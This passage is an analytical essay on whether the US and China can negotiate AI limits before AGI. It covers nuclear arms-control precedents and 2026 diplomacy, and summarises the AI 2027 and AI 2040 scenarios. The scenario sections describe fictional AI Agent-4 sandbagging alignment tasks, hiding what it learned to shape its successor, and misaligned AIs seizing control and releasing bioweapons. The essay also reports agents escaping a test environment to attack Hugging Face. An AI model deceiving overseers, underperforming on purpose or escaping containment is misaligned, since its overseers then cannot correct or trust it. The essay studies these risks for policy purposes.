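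The figures are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its own training run could do more to persuade Beijing than the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The decision would be more persuasive if the company did not also ask for tighter chip controls. That request is hard for Amodei to drop, because he thinks democracies can safely slow down only if they stay ahead. Combining restraint with chip controls makes sense in Washington but also makes the proposal look hostile in Beijing.

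ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* traces the disagreement to timelines, because Anthropic's case for chip controls assumes that AI will transform the world soon. A Chinese reader who does not expect this may see the policy as little more than an attempt to hold China back.

### The race against a German bomb

Mistrust has begun to change how some Chinese developers see their work. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September that he expected AI to match his programming skills within a year, but that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He compared letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI to "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". Zhang, who translated the post, calls the comparison abhorrent. In the race Liu refers to, the Allies badly overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb.

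Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would turn it into a weapon. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and left the scientists with a modest research programme. The Americans did not know this, and built up the Manhattan Project that year.

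In November 1944, an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that the original reason for it had gone, but almost everyone else carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. The race to beat Germany, which was not seriously competing, thus helped start an arms race with the Soviet Union, which hurried to build its own bomb.

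The "missile gap" was a different kind of mistake. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Americans could use satellites to correct their mistake about the missile gap because it was about the number of Soviet missiles. Anyone can similarly test how good China's released AI models are. But benchmarks don't show what Chinese leaders intend, just as photographs could not have shown what the German army had decided in 1942. Americans are therefore more likely to race against a Chinese national project that does not exist, as they did with Germany, than to be badly wrong about how good China's released models are.

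Rivals can also move faster than expected. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

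## Whether there will be time to negotiate before AGI

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, only 15 months after a United Nations commission gave up on the first plan to put atomic energy under international control. Governments that want to limit AI could also have less time than they expect.

### When the window opens and closes

Negotiation becomes possible when both governments take the danger from AGI seriously enough to give something up to avoid it. The opportunity ends when one of them expects to win soon and sees no reason to bargain. It can also end when people can build dangerous systems with so few chips that no inspector could find them.

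Forecasts seldom alarm governments as much as events do, so the window for negotiation probably opens when AI can already do alarming things. It closes when AI becomes capable enough to be decisive. Its length is therefore roughly the time AI takes to get from the first level of capability to the second. If that would take three years at the 2025 pace of progress, it would take about 19 months at the pace METR measured at Anthropic in October 2026, and less than four months at ten times the 2025 pace.

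Short timelines leave less time to negotiate before AGI, and the two governments have barely begun to talk. A fast takeoff also delays the start of serious negotiations, because the systems that would frighten officials into negotiating appear only months before the systems that would end the negotiation. With a long timeline and a fast takeoff, the period for serious negotiation might still be short, but diplomats would have years to prepare for it.

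The hardware limit matters even if nobody is ahead in the race. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A training run of 10^26 operations now needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for the same result to a third each year, 16 H100s will be able to match that run in 90 days about seven years from now. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, this would happen in about eight months.

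Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs. If computation grows threefold a year, each tenfold increase in the amount needed would add about two years. Slowing research on algorithms, as the MIRI treaty would, could also leave more time to negotiate.

### Why it helps not to know who will win

People find it easier to agree on rules when they cannot tell whom the rules will favour. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this a "veil of uncertainty" in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). The same idea could apply to AI.

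Suppose two countries are racing to build AGI. The winner gets benefits worth 100, the loser gets nothing, and the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If each country thinks it has an even chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, racing is worth 40 to each. A safe agreement that splits the benefits equally is worth 50 to each, so both should sign.

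If America and China both believe that America has a 90 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 72 to America and 8 to China. A deal is still possible, but America would want at least 72 of the 100. China would have to accept a permanent minority share and trust a much stronger country to keep giving it that share.

No division works if each country thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Racing then seems to be worth 56 to each, and together they would demand 112. In general, a deal is possible only if

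(1 − r)(p + q) ≤ 1

where r is the risk of catastrophe and p and q are the chances that each country gives itself of winning. Honest uncertainty keeps p + q close to 1. But Americans who expect AGI to come from software and Chinese who expect it to come from robots could both be confident of winning, which would be worse for a deal than if neither had any idea.

Fear of catastrophe can offset overconfidence about winning. If both governments put the risk at 50 percent, the condition holds however confident each is of winning. A government that expects to win may therefore still want to negotiate if it doubts it could control the AGI it built.

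The Cold War fits this account fairly well. In 1946, when only America had the bomb, it refused to give up its weapons until international controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused to accept controls while America kept them. The first talks on limiting long-range missiles began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly as many land-based ones as the United States. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and by 1969 satellites had also made missiles much easier to count.

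### How long agreements have taken

The table compares the length of five nuclear negotiations, measured from the first formal proposal, draft or session to the signing. For Iran, the count starts with the interim deal of 2013. Informal contacts often began earlier.

| Negotiation | Time taken | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | June 1946 to May 1948: 23 months | The talks ended in deadlock |
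| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 to July 1968: 35 months | In force since 1970 |
| SALT I | November 1969 to May 1972: 30 months | A five-year limit on offensive missiles, and a treaty on missile defences that lasted almost 30 years |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | November 1981 to December 1987: 72 months, including a break of almost 16 | In force for 31 years |
| Iran nuclear deal | November 2013 to July 2015: 20 months | America left 28 months after the deal took effect |

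Talks that began in December 2026 would finish in August 2028 if they took as long as those with Iran, in June 2029 if they took as long as SALT I, and in December 2032 if they took as long as the INF Treaty. All of these dates fall after March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Only the first falls before the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research. If the deadline is in the 2040s, talks at any of these speeds would finish in time.

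An AI deal might take less time than these precedents suggest, because the diplomats involved seldom had a deadline. It might also take longer, since the table leaves out most of the talks that failed, and an AI agreement would have to cover private companies whose products change every few months.

Negotiating quickly can make a deal less durable. President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, which saved time but made it easier for his successor to leave. A government in a hurry to reach an AI deal would probably do the same, although Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

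### How soon anyone could check compliance

Preparing to verify an agreement may take longer than writing it, though the simplest tools could be ready in months. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give exporters 180 days to add a way to check an advanced chip's location.

Checking what a chip is computing is much harder. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), written for RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually rely on a combination of these, but many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested.

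Features inside chips also take time to spread. Designing a new chip usually takes two years or more. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the most recent year make up 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold, and those from the last two years 84 percent. So chips whose design began now might provide most of the world's computing power by the end of 2029. A year later, a sixth of the world's computing power would still come from chips without the new features, and a secret project might need only a small part of that.

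Human inspectors can start sooner than verification that depends on new technology. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites less than seven months after their leaders signed the INF Treaty. Scher and Thiergart argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But an inspector who can count chips may still be unable to tell whether they are being used to train a forbidden model, and companies will resist showing their code to a foreign government. With less time to build better tools, each side will have to grant inspectors more access.

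### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Earlier talks had produced little. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government discussions on AI, but that the form and substance of those discussions were unclear. A year later in Lima, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and the Chinese government both put this in writing, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* describes reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months beforehand.

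After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump told reporters that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

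The first session took place four months later, during the eighth round of US–China trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). That round lasted eight hours and also covered tariffs and investment, so officials cannot have spent long on AI.

After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical apart from the name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and China an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November and a communication channel for incidents.

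The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because the dialogue is not necessarily about superintelligence. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the unresolved question is who would decide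 what counts as such a threat. If America decided alone, China would be promising to report whatever America considered dangerous.

The two governments also want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A month later the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported.

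On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

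Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account records no agreement on AI and no separate session of the Dialogue. But BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

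The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations, a much narrower promise. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes both versions. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's call for human control of AI but no agreement on military decisions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

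| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in writing in September | Agreed in writing in September |
| Incident channel | Agreed in writing, with no definition of an incident | Agreed in writing, with no definition of an incident |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Absent from Xinhua's account of the meeting |
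| Slower AI development | No commitment | No commitment |

The statement on nuclear weapons from 2024 therefore remains firmer than the broader military understanding of 2026, because both governments wrote it down.

### How much the talks are worth

Sceptics have several reasons for doubt. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The United States also tightened its controls on AI chips that week. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

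Asia Times (2026) reported that in July, Chinese state media and commentators suggested Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A government that believes this has reason to wait for better terms, which would leave less time to negotiate before AGI.

The case for optimism is that the American and Chinese governments kept talking even after American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of copying American models. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the Washington summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Scholars at Fudan University consider the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but if AGI is near, there may not be enough time for that cooperation to develop.

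Kyle Chan of Brookings expects any cooperation to begin with sharing non-sensitive technical information. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to establish regular talks before they need them. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against ruling them out.

On balance, the talks have made later agreements a little easier, but they have not yet covered the pace of development. The first session took place four months after the agreement to talk. At that rate, negotiators would hold few meetings on limits before 2028.

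### Whether a crisis would come in time

Many people expect governments to accept real limits only after a disaster. Some historical evidence supports this view. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow eight months later, and to a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, diplomats took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

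Both responses depended on earlier work. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. A crisis can also push governments to compete. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by building more missiles.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the nearest thing to a test case for AI. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform in July 2026, and the US and China agreed on an incident channel in September. Earlier events suggest that the attack contributed less to this agreement than the timing implies. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks, and American officials had said before the May summit that they would explore a regular channel on AI, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could pose a global cyber risk. By 21 July,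 Reuters was reporting plans for a September meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

So the break-in at most helped turn an existing idea into a commitment. The Mythos announcement may have mattered more, which suggests a convincing demonstration of what AI can do might alarm governments before anyone gets hurt.

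Huxiu's commentary proposes another trigger. It cites a CNN report that in the spring, a chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN published the story two days before the September trade talks, but neither government has linked the two. The story came out too late to explain the agreement in May, although officials may have known about the error long before.

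Some Americans proposed a slowdown after the break-in, but by early December neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to restrain its own developers. This is only weak evidence of how they would respond to a worse crisis, because the agents did no lasting damage.

A worse crisis might come too late for governments to negotiate a response. If AI were improving ten times as fast as it does now, it would make about four years' worth of progress at today's pace in the five months that diplomats needed after Chernobyl, and more than eight years' worth in the ten months between the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban. By then the successors of the system that caused the crisis might already be beyond anyone's control. If progress were slow, governments could wait for a warning and still have time to negotiate.

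Whose model caused the disaster would also matter. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals, Beijing might treat it as an attack. Bessent has already cited cyberattacks that use "dangerous" Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead. Both sides could conclude from the same accident that they must not let the other win.

Waiting for a crisis is therefore a poor plan when takeoff might be fast, but a crisis may still make a deal politically possible. If one occurred a year before it was too late for a deal, governments starting from nothing would probably not finish in time, since even the Iran deal took 20 months. Governments with a draft agreement, trained inspectors and a list of data centres might need only a few months.

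### Steps that fit a short window

The two countries could start by finishing the incident channel. The convention adopted after Chernobyl requires a country to report the nature, time and place of an accident. An AI version could list the events to report, such as a model escaping from a test, attacking systems abroad or being stolen. Agreeing on a list would not require inspections or slow either side down. But a government might still hide an embarrassing failure, as the Soviet government did for almost three days after Chernobyl.

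Trump and Xi could also write down what Bessent says they agreed about military decisions. Nobody could easily verify compliance, because software that recommends a strike looks much the same as software that launches one. A written rule would at least make clear whether it covers every military decision or only major operations.

Limits on development are harder, but they do not have to begin with a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that America would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from service without negotiating a written agreement. Each government could similarly require its AI developers to wait before using a new model to build the next one, as Amodei has proposed for American companies. It could drop the rule if the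 other side refused to match it.

Informal restraint may depend on good relations between rivals, and it may not last. The nuclear cuts of 1991 came when the Cold War was ending and neither side expected to gain much by cheating. When tensions were higher, in 1958, America, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union resumed them less than three years later. An informal pause in AI might also fail, but even a one-year pause could be valuable during a fast takeoff.

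Preparing for verification would be useful whether or not such a pause held. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker recommends building an incomplete system early, with gaps that governments could close quickly once they had the political will. The United States and China could begin by each opening one data centre to the other's inspectors, to test how much inspectors can learn without seeing a company's secrets. Each country would reveal very little while learning how much access a real agreement would need.

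Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their governments could bring a definition of an incident, the names of the officials who would answer an alert, and a date for the channel's first test.

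## Race and slowdown endings in scenario forecasts

No government has yet had to choose between racing and stopping with superintelligence only months away, so some forecasters try to learn about that choice by writing it out as a story. A scenario forecast gives dates and actors and works forward step by step, with each event following plausibly from earlier ones. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors call using this method to test a policy "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare explains as spelling out in detail how a proposal would work in practice.

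### The making of *AI 2027*

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance.

According to the AI Futures Project's online edition of *AI 2027*, the five authors wrote the story up to mid-2025, then repeatedly added what they thought would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies in an unfolding crisis.

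AI 2027 has two endings that branch from a decision in October 2027. The writers finished the race ending first and found it the most plausible. In it, AI kills almost everyone. They then returned to the October decision and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control from the same starting point, which led to the slowdown ending. The race ending is therefore a forecast, while the slowdown ending is more like a search for a way to avoid that outcome.

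### The road to the vote

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, and each model speeds up work on the next.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
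| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

These figures cover only progress in algorithms, which accounts for about half of AI progress in the story. The other half comes from computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so when algorithms improve ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves about five times as fast.

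China's leader commits to the race in mid-2026 and begins merging the country's AI companies into a group led by another fictional firm, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. China still trails after the theft because it has only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

With research going 25 to 50 times as fast as usual, two months bring as much algorithmic progress as four to eight ordinary years. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan. China also proposes an arms-control treaty, without success.

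Agent-4 arrives in September. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, and it now pursues research and influence instead of the goals its developers wrote down. Nobody can see this directly, but researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to, though either sign alone might have an innocent explanation.

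In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that a pause would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The committee votes 6–4 on the researchers' request.

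### The two endings

In the race ending, the majority votes to carry on. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. In November, China is three months behind and its leader is frightened by evidence that AI may be misaligned, so he offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the president agrees.

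In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 is advising most senior officials by 2028. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries hand their rearmament to AI-run factories, which are soon making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. But both AIs that design it are misaligned, and they build it to serve themselves. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

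In the slowdown ending, two committee members vote the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and the copies contradict one another. It turns out that Agent-4 had learned how AI works internally and hidden this so that it could shape its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

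The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in plain English, so people can read its plans. It makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but researchers can see how, and in January 2028 they produce an aligned model, Safer-2.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote in October 2027** | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and investigate |
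| **Safety research** | A small team, whose warnings OpenBrain ignores | Several dozen more experts, who find proof of deception |
| **Next model** | Agent-4 designs it | Researchers return to an older, more transparent design |
| **American rivals** | No merger | Five companies stop their AGI projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain |
| **China's wish for a joint slowdown** | America refuses because it is winning | Neither side trusts the other enough to agree |
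| **Superintelligence** | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| **Final treaty** | Two misaligned AIs design it | An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one design it |
| **Outcome** | Almost everyone is dead by mid-2030 | Humanity survives, and a small American group controls the most powerful AI |

The slowdown therefore delays superintelligence by only four months. In neither ending do the two governments agree on limits before it exists.

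### How much the slowdown depends on staying ahead

The slowdown uses up America's whole lead. By December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AI of about the same quality, and the United States pulls ahead again only because it has more chips. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry in an emergency, to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times China's share. The leaders of the merged companies cooperate in return for places in the joint project, so nobody sues. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, by 25 percent at first and by 40 percent later.

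Even then, the race continues. In February 2028 the president asks Safer-3 for advice on whether to hold back, race or make a deal. After consulting his advisers and the Oversight Committee, he chooses to race, an option Safer-3 sums up as "We win, they lose." In April some alignment researchers ask for more time to check Safer-4, because AI wrote most of the evidence that the model is safe. They don't get the time because DeepCent is too close behind.

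In the slowdown ending, the United States thus uses up its lead on safety work, and this could easily fail. If China had as many chips as the United States, or if the rival companies fought the merger in court, the same 6–4 vote might put DeepCent in front with a misaligned AI. This ending would also be hard to recommend to Beijing, because DeepCent's AI secretly betrays the Chinese government, and in 2030 AI systems help organise a coup there. Washington then controls a world government that carries the United Nations' name.

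The AI Futures Project says that slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but that the slowdown ending as a whole is not a recommendation. Kokotajlo has since given another reason to doubt that ending, in which researchers need about three months to get from the vote to an aligned model. When 80,000 Hours asked him in July 2026 whether that would be long enough, he answered that "most things take more than three months".

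### How the predictions have fared

Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), calls the predictions in *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far. Alexander says the story was right about how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. Other evidence from late 2026 gives a more mixed picture of its accuracy.

| In *AI 2027* | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023 |
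| AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and twice as fast by about the end of the year | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 |
| The leading company's best public model takes 10^27 operations to train by late 2025 | Most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 |
| China starts to merge its AI companies in mid-2026 | Chinese companies still train models separately and let anyone download many of them |
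| A misaligned AI stays inside its data centre to avoid suspicion | OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face |

The comparisons are rough. For instance, METR's figure covers all improvement in Anthropic's models, while the story's covers only improvement from algorithms. Still, the story's forecasts of the pace of research and the size of the lead have been fairly accurate. Its political forecasts have been the least accurate, because no Chinese national project has appeared. Without one, the committee's main argument for carrying on would be much weaker.

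AI 2027 presents its forecast through the end of 2026 as more reliable than the rest. That part mostly extends existing trends, while the forecast from 2027 on relies on guesses about what AI would do once it was speeding up its own development. A good record so far is therefore weak evidence for either ending.

The authors' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In April 2025 they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median for AI that can do all of a leading company's coding by a year and a half. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated AI research was the end of 2028, and the group's next scenario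 assumed superintelligence would come in 2030 unless governments intervened.

Some of these dates are medians and others are the dates of events in a scenario, so the swings look larger than they are. But a forecast that can move by several years in six months is a poor basis for a policy that works only if AGI arrives when predicted.

The story in *AI 2027* may depend less on the date than its title suggests. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later variant from the AI Futures Project, says that much the same events could take place in 2030 or 2035, and that takeoff speed matters more than the date. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything in about a year, but the scenario treats anything from about ten weeks to five years as plausible.

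The committee's choice would be easier at the slow end of that range. If AI only doubled the pace of research, a two-month lead would amount to four months of ordinary progress instead of several years. The committee could spend two months investigating Agent-4 without risking much.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. This time the story describes what the group thinks should happen, and the group calls it the least bad plan it knows of.

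In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the new president has to choose among five policies in 2029. These correspond closely to positions people already hold.

| Option | What the United States does | Closest existing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Agrees with China on a slowdown that both can check | A negotiated version of moving quickly now and slowing down near the end |
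| **Plan B** | Sabotages Chinese projects to gain time | Deterrence by sabotage |
| **Plan C** | Spends its lead on safety | The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* |
| **Plan D** | Races to superintelligence | Aschenbrenner's case for racing, without the pause |
| **Plan S** | Shuts down advanced AI development | MIRI's draft treaty |

The president chooses Plan A. China agrees because it shares many of America's worries and is losing the race, so a tie would be an improvement. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can.

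The first step is to control the supply of new chips, which come from only a few factories. Inspectors then trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and the authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of these chips. Both countries move them to licensed data centres that the other can audit. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but the authors think it would take only one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours reports that the equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

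Companies would have to publish their research, including how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights." Outsiders could then check for dangerous methods or hidden loyalties, and other companies and countries could catch up. Aschenbrenner gives the opposite advice, which is to lock down the laboratories.

The deal also has to address compute overhang. If the deal broke down after several years, both sides could restart the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. The proposal therefore calls for new data centres to be easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or both could build theirs abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The threat resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but the two sides agree on it in advance, and neither has to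 bomb the other's territory.

AI keeps improving under a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at the level of the best human experts, because they think they can still contain such systems even if some are misaligned. AI systems from different companies and countries watch for bad behaviour, and very large numbers of AI researchers work on alignment. Even with this limit, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the rest live on a dividend from the AI economy.

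Superintelligence follows in 2040, once researchers are confident that they have solved alignment. If they haven't, the plan allows the pause to continue. Alexander would accept a delay until 2100 if trustworthy AI advised it.

### Why not wait longer

The authors give three main reasons for not planning a longer pause from the start. Treaties collapse, as the START agreements and the Iran deal did. China or the United States might use the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors missed to build a secret AI, although the authors calculate that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Finally, better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous system on hardware too small to find.

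*AI 2040* estimates a 48 percent chance that the deal would fail or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the cumulative chance would be 51 percent by 2040 and 86 percent after 30 years. The risk might fall as the two sides got used to the deal, but a long pause needs a far more durable agreement than a short one.

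The danger from algorithms is harder to handle than the danger from chips because inspectors can't count algorithms, so Plan A also has to slow research on them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that publishing the research would speed it up, because open publication has driven most progress in AI. The commenter wanted only security-cleared researchers, watched by officials from both countries, to see new ideas. Another commenter replied that either government could then run a dangerous algorithm without the other knowing.

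Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts that it would work as written. He expects people who use AI to study alignment to settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He thinks the plan is most likely to succeed by frightening leaders into a full shutdown. Kokotajlo's team concedes that a shutdown might be better than Plan A, but considers it less stable and harder to win support for.

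Even if governments adopted Plan A, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Friedman cites individual estimates of 3 to 15 percent. Combining the 5 to 20 percent range with Kokotajlo's estimate gives about a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

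Kokotajlo's 15 percent chance of catastrophe under a deal looks low beside the 48 percent chance that the deal fails. He thinks a loss of control is more likely than not in a race. If a failed deal restarted a race as dangerous as before, failures alone would cause catastrophe at least 24 percent of the time. His figure makes sense only if most failures are partial, or if the years before a failure make the later race much safer.

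### Monitoring and relative power

Friedman mainly objects that Plan A assumes the political change it needs. A story cannot test whether governments would sign a deal if its author has already decided that they will. Alexander partly concedes this, saying that the authors chose to make America wise in the story. They did require China to behave believably.

Monitoring lets each country see what the other is doing, but it does not settle how much power each should have. Mowshowitz reports that several critics think China would never accept permanent second place, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. If these critics are right about both countries, the two would not agree to any deal, however good the inspections.

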